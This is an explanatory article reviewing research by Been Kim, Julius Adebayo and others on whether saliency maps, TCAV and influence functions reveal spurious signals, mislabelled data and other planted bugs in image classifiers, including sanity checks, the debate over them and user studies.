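# Been Kim's research on when post hoc explanations fail their users

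## What post hoc explanations are and why they needed testing

A post hoc explanation is information extracted from a trained machine-learning model to show a person why the model gives its outputs. Engineers and doctors use these explanations because nobody can tell why a modern image classifier made a decision by looking directly at its millions of numerical parameters. Been Kim, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, has built and tested explanation methods. She and Julius Adebayo, the lead author, co-wrote a series of papers in which they planted a known defect in a model and then checked whether explanations of the finished model revealed it.

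Suppose an engineer receives a classifier that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. Most of the pneumonia images in the training data came from one hospital, whose scanners print a small tag in the corner, and the classifier has learned to rely on the tag. The tag is a spurious signal, meaning an input feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. Her test images come from the same hospitals, so the measured accuracy is high, but the classifier would miss sick patients at a hospital without the tag. Before approving the model, she wants to know whether an explanation method would reveal the tag. That depends first on which of three families of explanation she uses.

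### Feature attribution

Feature attribution takes the trained model, one image and one class, here "pneumonia", and returns a relevance score for every pixel. Displayed as a picture, the scores form an attribution map, often called a saliency map or heat map. A bright patch over the tag would warn the engineer that the model might be relying on it.

The simplest method is the gradient. If *x* is the image and *S(x)* the score that the model gives to the class, the map is

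$$E_{\text{grad}}(x)=\frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

Each entry in a gradient map measures how much the class score would change if that pixel changed by a tiny amount. Gradient maps tend to look noisy. They can also miss important features when the score levels off. If the tag alone pushes the pneumonia score to its ceiling, a slightly brighter tag barely changes it, so the gradient there is close to zero.

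SmoothGrad deals with the noise. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, with Kim among the co-authors, add random noise to the image *n* times, compute a gradient map for each copy and average the maps:

$$E_{\text{SG}}(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}E_{\text{grad}}(x+g_i),\qquad g_i\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

The SmoothGrad paper conjectured that the gradient fluctuates sharply between images that look identical to a person, so its average over nearby images means more than its value at one image. Averaging over more than about 50 noisy copies of an image made little further difference.

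Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, deals with the levelling off. The user picks a baseline image $\bar{x}$ that stands for the absence of any feature, usually a black image. The method then accumulates gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the real image:

$$E_{\text{IG}}(x)=(x-\bar{x})\odot\int_0^1 E_{\text{grad}}(p_t)\,dt,\qquad p_t=(1-t)\,\bar{x}+t\,x$$

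Here $p_t$ is the image a fraction *t* of the way along the line, and ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The scores add up to $S(x)-S(\bar{x})$, a property called completeness. For a linear model $S(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ and a baseline of zero, the gradient map is $(w_1,w_2)$, while Integrated Gradients gives $(w_1x_1,w_2x_2)$, each pixel's contribution to the score. A pixel with the same value as the baseline always scores zero, so with a black baseline the method can never highlight a black pixel.

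Guided Backpropagation changes the gradient computation. Backpropagation computes a network's gradient layer by layer, from the output back to the input. Many of the network's units are ReLUs, which pass on positive values and turn negative ones into zero. Guided Backpropagation discards negative values whenever the backward computation passes through a ReLU, so only positive contributions reach the input. The resulting maps are crisp, with clean outlines.

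The later experiments also use these relatives:

| Method | How it scores the input |
|---|---|
| Gradient × input | Multiplies the gradient map by the image |
| SmoothGrad Squared, VarGrad | Square the SmoothGrad map, or take the variance of the noisy maps in place of their average |
| Expected Gradients | Integrated Gradients with baselines drawn from the training set |
| GradCAM | Uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer, which gives a coarse map of regions |
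| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies the GradCAM map by the Guided Backpropagation map |
| DeConvNet, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) | Change the backward computation by rules of their own |
| PatternNet, PatternAttribution | Split the input into signal and noise and pass back relevance for the signal |
| LIME, SHAP | Fit a simple model to the network's behaviour around one image and read the scores off it |

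### Concepts and training examples

TCAV, short for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, measures sensitivity to a concept that the user defines by example images. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*. To use it, the engineer would collect a few dozen images that show the tag and a batch of random images. She runs both sets through the network and records the activations, the outputs of the units, at one chosen layer. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets of activations. The vector perpendicular to its boundary, pointing towards the tag images, is the concept activation vector *v*. For an X-ray *x* with activations *f(x)* at that layer, the sensitivity score is

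$$\text{sensitivity}(x)=\nabla h(f(x))\cdot v$$

where *h* is the part of the network that turns those activations into the pneumonia score. A positive value means that a small step towards "tag" raises the score. The TCAV score is the share of all pneumonia images with a positive sensitivity, so what comes out is a single number between 0 and 1 for the whole class.

Even a random set of images yields a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random images, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. The engineer also has to supply the tag images and so must already suspect the tag, a limit that no statistical test removes. The tests with an unknown signal that Adebayo and Kim published in 2022 examine cases where the engineer has no such suspicion.

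Training point ranking looks for the answer in the training data. It takes the model, the training set and one test image, and returns the training examples in order of their influence on the model's loss (its numerical error) or prediction for that image. The direct way to find the influence of an example is to delete it, retrain the model and compare, which is far too slow for thousands of examples. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, borrowed a tool from statistics that estimates the result without retraining. For a training example *z* out of *n*, the estimated change in the test loss after removing *z* is

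$$\Delta L(z_{\text{test}})\approx\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}})^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z)$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and *H* for the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. A positive value means the model would do worse on this test image without *z*. If the top-ranked examples for an X-ray all carried the tag, an attentive engineer might notice the pattern.

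### Two questions about an explanation

An explanation can fail the engineer in two ways. The map may hardly depend on what the model has learned, in which case a bright or dark corner means nothing. Or the map may be accurate, and she may still approve the model after seeing it. The later experiments therefore measure separately whether an explanation reflects the model and whether it helps a person do a task.

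In 2017 researchers had little evidence on either. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledged that no ground truth existed for judging maps. They inspected a random sample of 200 images by eye and preferred maps that highlighted the object rather than the background. This is a poor standard for the engineer because a faithful map of her classifier should highlight the corner of the image, but the standard would favor a method that always outlined the lungs.

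Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, objected that the field relied on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it". They argued that people need explanations when the formal statement of a problem is incomplete. Sorting letters by postal code needs none, because mistakes do little harm or because long use has validated the system. But nobody can list every situation in which a complex system may fail, or write every form of unfair treatment into an objective. An explanation is then supposed to let a person check what the accuracy figure leaves out, so researchers should test whether people can do this with it.

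Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed three levels of test. Application-grounded evaluation puts domain experts on the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses, and uses explanations written by humans as a baseline. Human-grounded evaluation gives lay people a simplified task, such as predicting the model's output from an explanation. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and measures a formal proxy for explanation quality, such as sparsity. It needs few resources, but they thought it most appropriate for kinds of models already validated in experiments with people.

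The TCAV paper contains a human-grounded test that comes close to the engineer's problem. Kim and colleagues wrote captions into photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained four networks, varying how often the caption matched the picture. They then ran the networks on photographs without captions to see whether each one had relied on the picture or the caption. TCAV scores closely tracked this approximate ground truth. Fifty crowd workers looked at SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients maps for two of the networks and rated how important the picture and the caption had been. They got the right answer from the maps 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. This result counts against SmoothGrad, which Kim had helped invent, but it doesn't establish that people do better with TCAV, because no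 worker saw a TCAV score.

### The 2018 sanity checks

When people do poorly with saliency maps, the problem could be the maps or the people reading them. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018, with Kim as last author) describes a way to test the maps alone, without any ground truth. If a map reflects what a model has learned, destroying that learning should change the map.

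For the weight test, they computed a map from a trained network, replaced the weights of the top layer (the one nearest the output) with random numbers, and computed the map again. They then did the same to each lower layer in turn until no learned weights remained. This took 17 steps with Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. For the label test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorized more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network does no better than chance on new images, so its maps ought to differ from those of a network trained on the true labels.

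To compare maps they used rank correlation, which checks whether two maps put the pixels in the same order of importance, and SSIM, the structural similarity index. For a small patch at the same place in maps *A* and *B*, SSIM is

$$\text{SSIM}(A,B)=\frac{k_1+2\,m_A m_B}{k_1+m_A^2+m_B^2}\cdot\frac{k_2+2\,c_{AB}}{k_2+v_A+v_B}$$

where *m* is the mean of the patch, *v* its variance, $c_{AB}$ the covariance of the two patches, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ are constants that depend on the range of pixel values. The average over all patches is 1 for identical images. Gradient maps compared with pure noise scored about 0.0003.

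Gradient and GradCAM maps changed substantially and passed. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed the weight test because their maps stayed almost the same however much of the network was random. In one example, a network estimated bone age from a child's skeletal X-ray, and the Guided Backpropagation map looked virtually identical after the researchers randomized every weight. An edge detector, which traces the outlines in an image without using a model, produced very similar pictures. The label test was less clear-cut. Guided Backpropagation maps changed, but they still covered most of the digit in an image of a handwritten 0, and an analyst could easily have thought they made sense.

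With Integrated Gradients and gradient × input, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized. The rank correlation also stayed high when the researchers ignored the signs of the scores, but it dropped to zero almost at once when they included them. Both methods multiply by the input, so even a random gradient produces a noisy copy of the picture.

### The dispute over the randomization test

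The first objections were to an earlier workshop paper by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied with a note defending Integrated Gradients, their own method. They attributed its apparent insensitivity to two choices: ignoring the signs of the scores and counting the black background. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical handwritten-digit image are black and score zero whatever the network. When signs were kept, the correlation fell to zero. The full *Sanity Checks* paper reported results both with and without signs, which is why its result is split. Sundararajan and Taly acknowledged that people look at the pictures, not the numbers, and that the pictures needed more work.

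Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, attacked the choice of tasks. In a handwritten-digit image the digit is the only thing there, so a random network and a trained one may both produce a map of the digit, and the similarity reveals nothing about the method. In causal terms, the task determines both the trained model and the images on which the researcher compares maps, and so confounds the comparison. Their remedy makes the task *t* explicit and sums over several tasks:

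$$\Lambda(x)=\sum_t\big[E(x;M_t)-E(x;M')\big]\Pr(t\mid x)$$

where $M_t$ is a model trained on task *t* and $M'$ a random one. They built tasks for which the right map was known. In one, a rectangle or circle might appear beside the digit, and one network learned to name the shape while another learned to name the digit. In another, each image joined two photographs, say an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. On these tasks Guided Backpropagation passed too. Its maps differed from those of a random network and highlighted the object that mattered.

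These results, which rest on example maps judged by eye, refute the claim that Guided Backpropagation always ignores the model. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) likewise concludes that failure on one task does not prove a method is generally insensitive to weights. But Yona and Greenfeld accept that on the ordinary digit task the trained and random networks give nearly the same Guided Backpropagation map. The results therefore offer little reassurance to the engineer, who cannot tell from a single map whether hers is a similar case. Yona and Greenfeld also agree that a debugging tool must depend on the model, but they argue that, once the tasks are fair, the test is too weak to separate one method from another.

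Kokhlikyan and colleagues reran the checks in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) and found that every method they tried that leaves backpropagation unmodified was sensitive to random weights, in line with the 2018 grouping. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues showed that measuring similarity with SSIM gives noisy maps an advantage. Two unrelated noisy maps have a covariance near zero, which pushes the second factor of the formula towards zero, so a meaningless map does very well on the test. They also pointed out that randomizing from the top leaves the early layers intact. If those layers do not respond to a pixel, no network built on them can, and a faithful map should give that pixel a low score both before and after randomization. This second objection no longer applies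 once every layer is random, as in the bone-age example. Still, when Binder and colleagues covered parts of images and measured how the prediction changed, Guided Backpropagation matched the changes better than the plain gradient did, and they warned against using the randomization test to rank methods.

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) revised the test in two ways. One version randomizes the weights from the bottom layer up and averages maps over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing them. This narrowed the largest SSIM gap between methods only slightly, from 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. The other version drops SSIM and measures how much the entropy of a map, roughly its disorder, rises once all weights are random. It ranks Guided Backpropagation above the gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse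 of the 2018 order. It also sometimes ranks a purely random map above real methods, so its rankings need caution as well. Every method's maps changed to some degree, so all the methods pass if the test is scored yes or no.

Researchers still use the test. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) applies it as a complementary diagnostic, and *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) uses a variant that randomizes ten layers picked at random. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats the 2018 checks as necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass both and still be uninformative for the job at hand. The engineer's job is to find the tag, and in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested explanations against specific bugs of that kind.

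## Four kinds of bug and a study with 54 people

Adebayo and colleagues define a bug as contamination in the training or prediction process that makes a model give wrong predictions or learn associations that lead to errors. They sort bugs by where the contamination enters. Data contamination is a defect in the training images or labels, such as the hospital tag. Model contamination is a defect in the parameters, as when a programming error resets some weights to random values. Test-time contamination is a defect in the input, as when a hospital gives the pneumonia classifier a kind of image that was absent from its training data.

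In a review that NeurIPS published with the paper by Adebayo and colleagues, one reviewer found these categories neither sound nor complete. An adversarial example, an input altered to fool a model, might count as a fault of the data or of the model. Pretraining on badly chosen unlabelled data can cause faults that the categories leave out. Adebayo and colleagues accept that the scheme covers only standard supervised learning and may not fit bugs with several causes. The objection hardly affects their experiments, because they planted every bug and knew its source.

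### Spurious backgrounds

The first experiment is the closest to the engineer's problem. Adebayo and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on 8,600 images to tell birds from dogs. They placed every bird on a sky background and every dog in a bamboo forest. When test images showed only sky or bamboo, the network gave the matching animal label 97% of the time. It had clearly learned to use the backgrounds, so a faithful map should highlight them.

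To measure this, they compared the maps with two masks, using SSIM. The strict mask assigns all the relevance to the background and none to the animal. The relaxed mask multiplies the strict one by the map *E* that the same method produces for the background alone:

$$m_{\text{relaxed}}=m_{\text{strict}}\odot E(x_{\text{background}})$$

Across 190 images, the average similarity to the relaxed mask ranged from 0.78 for SHAP to 0.98 for VarGrad, while random noise scored about 0.000003. On the strict mask, 13 of the 15 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, but SmoothGrad Squared scored 0.063 and VarGrad 0.075.

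VarGrad has the best score on one mask and nearly the worst on the other. Because the relaxed mask contains the method's own output, a high score mainly means that the map of the background stays the same when an animal is in front of it. The strict mask is independent of the method, but it assumes that the model ignores the animal, and the 97% figure shows only that the background is enough for a correct answer.

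Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods can diagnose this bug. However, they report no mask scores for a normal model on the same pictures, and a method that highlighted bamboo regardless of what the model had learned would score just as well. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, ran this kind of comparison with a translucent watermark on photographs of cats and dogs. They trained one group of networks with the watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, a second with it on half of each, and a third without it. The first group came to rely on the watermark. Its score on a standard measure of accuracy, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer predicted the animal.

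Yet all five attribution methods that Clark and colleagues tried, including Integrated Gradients, gave the watermarked area about twice the average importance in all three groups. In a comparison of the first two groups, whether the watermark had predicted the label explained at most 3% of the variation in that importance. They did not test the plain gradient or SmoothGrad, and attribution methods may give more importance to a bright watermark than to a forest. Still, a highlighted hospital tag is weaker evidence that a model relies on the tag than the 2020 scores suggest.

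### Mislabelled training examples

For the second bug, Adebayo and colleagues flipped the labels of 10% of the training images of birds and dogs. Test accuracy was 88%, compared with 94% for the normal model. For individual training images, they then compared the map from a model trained with the wrong label for that image with the map from a model trained with the right one. If the two maps look the same, nobody can spot the wrong label from the map. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for all methods, so the maps were probably of little use for this.

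One reviewer of Adebayo and colleagues' paper argued that, to find out why a model misclassifies an example, they should have attributed the model's loss instead of its score for a class. This is reasonable, because the loss is computed directly from the label, while the score depends on a training image's label only through that image's small effect on training. The experiment is therefore evidence against using ordinary attribution maps to find wrong labels, but it doesn't show whether maps of the loss would do better.

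### Re-initialized weights

For the third bug, Adebayo and colleagues repeated the weight test from the 2018 sanity checks with more methods, using VGG-16, another classifier trained on ImageNet. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, DeConvNet, PatternNet, PatternAttribution, one variant of LRP and a related method called DeepTaylor changed little when they randomized the weights of the higher layers.

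These methods all modify backpropagation and favour positive contributions as they pass relevance down. Adebayo and colleagues link the result to a 2019 proof by Sixt, Granz and Landgraf. A backward pass multiplies one matrix per layer, and under such rules the product converges to a matrix of rank 1, which turns every vector into a multiple of the same fixed vector. The signal from the top layers can then change the strength of the map but not its pattern.

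An unchanged map isn't always a fault, though. When Binder and colleagues randomized single layers of ResNet-34, the scores for the 1,000 classes stayed significantly correlated with the original scores. ResNets have skip connections, which carry signals past a layer, so the model still behaves partly as before and a faithful map should stay partly the same. This objection doesn't apply to the 2020 result, because VGG-16 has no skip connections, but it would apply if someone repeated the test on a ResNet.

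### Out-of-distribution inputs

The fourth bug is giving a model inputs unlike its training data. Adebayo and colleagues tested this with Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. They compared the maps from a network trained on these pictures with maps of the same pictures from networks trained on handwritten digits, on birds and dogs, and on ImageNet. With the ImageNet network, the similarity was 0.57 for the gradient, 0.67 for Integrated Gradients and 0.87 for VarGrad, but only 0.12 for PatternAttribution. So with many methods, the map of a shoe could easily look sensible to a person even if the model was trained on other kinds of pictures.

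For most of the methods, however, the maps' pixel rankings were almost uncorrelated. The rank correlation was about −0.002 for both the gradient and Integrated Gradients. Adebayo and colleagues describe essentially no correlation, but Guided Backpropagation maps from the clothes and digit networks had a rank correlation of 0.51.

A reviewer of Adebayo and colleagues' paper asked how to interpret maps that look alike but rank the pixels differently, and which class such a map explains, since a digit classifier has no class for a shoe. A likely answer to the first question is that SSIM reflects the outline of the garment and the empty background, which both maps share, while the ranking also depends on the order of hundreds of pixels inside the outline. The warning against judging maps by eye still holds, because people see the outline too.

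Software can compare rankings where people can't. In *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) divide images into regions and rank the regions by their average attribution across a whole test set. They compare the audited model's ranking with those of two other models, one trained on balanced data and one trained to predict a suspected attribute, such as the patient's sex. They use statistical tests instead of inspecting individual maps. The auditor must still name the attribute in advance and have data labelled with it.

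### What 54 people made of the maps

To find out how people use attribution maps, Adebayo and colleagues recruited 54 participants through a university mailing list. More than 80% of them reported past experience with machine learning. Each participant played a quality tester at a start-up that sells animal classifiers. The classifier, a ResNet-50, distinguished ten breeds of dog. Participants saw dogs of four breeds at a time, each with the predicted breed and an attribution map, and rated whether the model was ready for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). They also gave a reason for their rating: wrong labels, correct labels, an unexpected explanation, an expected explanation, or another reason in their own words.

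The maps came from the gradient, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients, and the model was in one of five conditions:

- The normal model had no planted bug.
- The spurious model had learned from images in which each breed had its own background, such as snow for the Great Pyrenees and a canyon for the beagle.
- The random-label model had learned from labels that were all random.
- The top-layer model had lost the weights of its last layer.
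- In the out-of-distribution condition, a normal model received breeds that it had never seen.

For three of these conditions the paper gives median ratings, and its appendix adds most of the means:

| Model | Gradient: median (mean) | SmoothGrad: median (mean) | Integrated Gradients: median (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 (3.88) | 4 (3.77) | 3 (2.81) |
| Spurious | 2 (2.35) | 2 (1.98) | 3 (3.05) |
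| Random labels | 1 (not given) | 2 (1.31) | 1 (1.94) |

The last row contains an error. If the median is 2, at least half the ratings are 2 or higher, so the mean can't be below 1.5. The medians for SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients were probably swapped. Either way, the participants clearly rejected the random-label model.

According to the paper's abstract, people "fail to identify defective models using attributions" and rely mainly on predictions. The claim about predictions is well supported for the random-label, top-layer and out-of-distribution conditions, where the models named the wrong breeds and participants mostly gave that as their reason. But the claim about attributions doesn't follow. Someone who sees a beagle labelled as a pug doesn't need an attribution map, so these conditions can't show whether the maps would have been enough on their own. A reviewer of Adebayo and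 colleagues' paper pointed out that participants could choose only one reason and that a wrong label is more obvious than an odd map, and suggested asking only about images the model had classified correctly.

The random-label condition also differs from the bug in the earlier measurements, where 10% of the labels were wrong and the model still worked fairly well. In the user study, all the labels were random, which ruins the predictions. The study therefore provides no evidence on whether people can detect a modest number of wrong labels.

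The spurious model is the fairest test of the abstract's claim, because Adebayo and colleagues tested it on images with the planted backgrounds, where the labels gave participants little sign of the problem. The results for this model only partly support the claim. Its mean rating was lower than the normal model's by 1.5 points with gradient maps and 1.8 points with SmoothGrad. Adebayo and colleagues report that, for all three methods, a majority gave as their reason that the map did not highlight what they expected. But the axis on their chart of reasons is marked only up to 40%, so "majority" may mean the largest group rather than more than half. Many participants noticed that something was wrong, but they rejected this model less firmly than the others, and some still recommended it.

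The claim is much better supported for Integrated Gradients. Participants rated the spurious model at 3.05 and the normal one at 2.81, so the maps didn't help them tell the two apart. They also rated the normal model significantly lower with Integrated Gradients than with the other two methods, and the spurious model significantly higher. However, the significance tests only compare methods within one condition, and supporting the claim would require comparing the normal model with the spurious one.

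The study also had no group that saw no maps, so nobody can be sure that the maps caused the drop of 1.5 to 1.8 points. The pictures had changed too, and a Newfoundland pasted onto sand dunes may look suspicious even without a map. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) included such a group in experiments with 1,150 people. In one experiment, a classifier separated huskies from wolves by the background. Participants studied its answers with or without maps, then predicted its answers on new images. Compared with the group without maps, participants who had seen SmoothGrad maps were about 20% more accurate, those with Integrated Gradients 15% and those with gradient maps 6%.

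That supports the view that maps, even those made with Integrated Gradients, can help people notice a background bias. But when Colin and colleagues tested six methods on a set of ImageNet pictures, half of which the model had misclassified, participants did no better with any of them than with no maps. Their participants also only had to predict what the model would do, while participants in the 2020 study had to decide whether to sell it. A person may understand how a model behaves without concluding that the behavior is unacceptable.

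Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that most people can recognise dogs, so the participants could check the predictions themselves. In a task where they had no expertise, they might have relied more on the maps. Another reviewer of the paper considered the study "not quite thorough" because it left aside how much participants knew about the training data and how the researchers had explained the maps to them. Both points matter for the engineer, who can't diagnose pneumonia herself but may know that the images came from several hospitals.

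### First results for TCAV and influence functions

In the appendix, Adebayo and colleagues briefly tried the two other families of explanation. TCAV's ranking of the background concept suggested that the method might detect the spurious signal. For influence functions, they took 50 inputs with a spurious background and looked at the top 1% of training points (86 images) for each. On average, 91% of these were spurious.

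The figure is encouraging but hard to interpret, because the appendix doesn't give the share of spurious images in the whole training set. If the set was the one with birds on sky and dogs in bamboo, every image had a planted background, and "spurious" presumably means having the same background as the input. A random selection would then score about 50%. Since background and animal always went together, a method that ranked dog images first when given a dog would score well.

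A later experiment separates the two more clearly. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a classifier that had learned to rely on a red patch to tell sheep from cows. It mistook a sheep without the patch for a cow. GradCAM could not reveal the cause, because the test image contained no patch to highlight. A map of the pixels that mattered in the most influential training image did highlight the patch.

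To find wrong labels, Adebayo and colleagues ranked the training images by self-influence, which measures how much an example affects its own loss. Mislabelled examples tend to score high because the rest of the data gives them little support, according to *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025). For 50 examples, they had to check 11% of the training set on average, compared with about half the set to reach a given image in a random order.

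Later results suggest that this success depends on the task. Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions*, relabelled 20% of the handwritten nines in a training set as fours. With a suitable threshold on the influence scores, they caught almost 90% of the wrong labels and wrongly flagged only 0.4% of the other images. In a set of chest X-rays, they changed 20% of the positive labels for fluid around the lungs to negative. The mislabelled X-rays again tended to have higher scores, but they were much less clearly separated from the others.

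Adebayo and colleagues warned that both TCAV and influence functions needed considerably more testing. They followed up with *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), which tests all three families when the user doesn't know which signal to look for.

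## When nobody says what to look for

By 2022, researchers had used LIME to show that a classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them, and the 2020 tests had found that attribution maps highlight planted backgrounds. Yet user studies kept finding that people struggle to spot such spurious signals. Adebayo and colleagues attributed the conflict to prior knowledge. In the successful demonstrations, researchers had mostly known or suspected the signal before looking for it, but an engineer who receives a finished model may have no hint of it.

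The engineer also needs an explanation most when the signal is unknown. If she suspected the hospital tag, she could paste it onto other X-rays and see whether the predictions changed, without an explanation method. Otherwise, the model's high test accuracy gives her no sign that it relies on the tag. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) describes this problem as common.

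### A hospital tag on children's hand X-rays

The main example in the 2022 paper is a classifier that assigns X-rays of children's hands to one of five stages, from infancy to post-puberty. Adebayo and colleagues pasted a tag reading "MGH" onto the pre-puberty images in a training set of 12,282 X-rays. They did the same with two other signals, a pattern of vertical stripes and a blurred background, and repeated the experiment with knee X-rays and photographs of ten dog breeds.

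A model trained on tagged images doesn't necessarily rely on the tag, so they defined a spurious score to check. Let *f(x)* be the class that the model predicts for image *x*, *x + c* the same image with signal *c* added, and *j* the class that had the signal in training:

$$\text{score}_{c,j}(f)=\Pr\big[f(x+c)=j\;\big|\;f(x)\neq j\big]$$

If the model assigns 100 untagged X-rays to stages other than pre-puberty, and adding the tag switches 90 of them to pre-puberty, the score is 0.90. Adebayo and colleagues called a model spurious if it scored above 0.85 for a planted signal, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three signals and every class. They acknowledge that a normal model may still rely on a signal they didn't test.

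The upper cut-off is strict, since in a model that scores above 0.85, the tag almost always overrides the anatomy of the hand. An explanation method that misses such heavy reliance on the tag would probably miss weaker reliance too.

### Three measures for attribution maps

Adebayo and colleagues used SSIM to compare the maps from a spurious model and a normal model. In the table below, $E_{\text{spu}}$ and $E_{\text{norm}}$ are the maps from the two models, and *g* is the spurious model's ideal map, which gives relevance only to the signal.

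| Measure | What SSIM compares | Desired value |
|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection | $E_{\text{spu}}$(tagged image) with *g* | High |
| Cause for concern | $E_{\text{spu}}$(clean image) with $E_{\text{norm}}$(clean image) | Low |
| False alarm | $E_{\text{norm}}$(tagged image) with $E_{\text{spu}}$(tagged image) | Low |
| False alarm against the ideal map | $E_{\text{norm}}$(tagged image) with *g* | Low |

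The cause-for-concern measure represents the case where the user doesn't know about the signal. An engineer who has never heard of the tag may look only at X-rays without it. If both models' maps look the same on those images, nothing will alert her.

These are the results for the hand X-rays:

| Signal and measure | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
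| Tag: known-signal detection | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag: cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag: false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Tag: false alarm against the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Blur: known-signal detection | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur: cause for concern | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur: false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

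All four methods highlight the tag when the model relies on it. Guided Backpropagation, which failed the 2018 weight test, does so best. But the normal model's maps also highlight the tag, much as Clark and colleagues later found with their watermark. On the dog photographs, the normal model's gradient maps matched the ideal map better (0.76) than the spurious model's did (0.71).

The blur results suggest that attribution maps fail for a signal that people can't easily see, even when the investigator knows about it. Such signals occur in real data. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) note in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* that networks can predict a patient's sex from a brain scan, although clinicians generally can't identify the features that reveal it. However, another table in the 2022 paper's appendix seems to report the same comparison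 with the ideal map but gives higher scores for the blur, from 0.49 to 0.92. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy, so the low figures need confirmation.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal the unknown tag, but only Guided Backpropagation's score fits that conclusion. On their scale, an SSIM of 0.2 to 0.4 means weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. The cause-for-concern scores of the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients lie between 0.35 and 0.39, so for these methods the maps of the two models looked only weakly alike, even on clean X-rays.

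The engineer still might not notice anything. Two normal models trained from different random starting weights might also produce maps that differ this much, and the paper gives no score for such a pair. She also has only one model, so even if its maps differ from a normal model's, she has nothing to compare them with.

Finding an unspecified problem in a model can be hard even with a normal model for comparison. In *Auditing Visualizations*, Denain and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether visualization methods produce different pictures for normal models and for models trained to behave abnormally. The methods detected starkly abnormal models but did poorly on subtler ones, and they often failed to identify the images that triggered the abnormal behaviour, such as those containing a spurious cue.

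### Concepts and training examples

For TCAV, Adebayo and colleagues used six clinical concepts, the parts of the hand and wrist that radiologists inspect to judge bone age. A radiologist marked these regions on the X-rays. The researchers also added the planted signals as concepts and compared the distributions of TCAV scores with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two samples could come from the same distribution.

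When Adebayo and colleagues tested for each spurious signal directly, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. When they compared only the clinical concepts, they found no significant difference between normal and spurious models for any of the three signals. The tag did not noticeably change the scores for wrist or finger joints, so an engineer who tests only the anatomy would see nothing unusual. But a non-significant result can come from too little data, and the paper gives neither the size of the differences nor the p-values. The researchers also found TCAV less prone to false alarms than attribution maps, but they don't state exactly which samples the false-alarm test compared.

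Training point ranking had the same weakness and another. When a test image had the signal, more of the top-ranked training images also had it if the model was spurious. But to detect this, the user would have to choose such a test image and then notice what the top-ranked images have in common.

A common quality check for these rankings can make matters worse. It measures the fraction of top-ranked training images in the same class as the test image, on the theory that a good model treats pre-puberty hands as similar to each other. But in the contaminated data, every tagged image is pre-puberty, so a model that only matches tags will rank pre-puberty images at the top and score better than a normal model. Adebayo and colleagues warn that this gives "illusory confidence".

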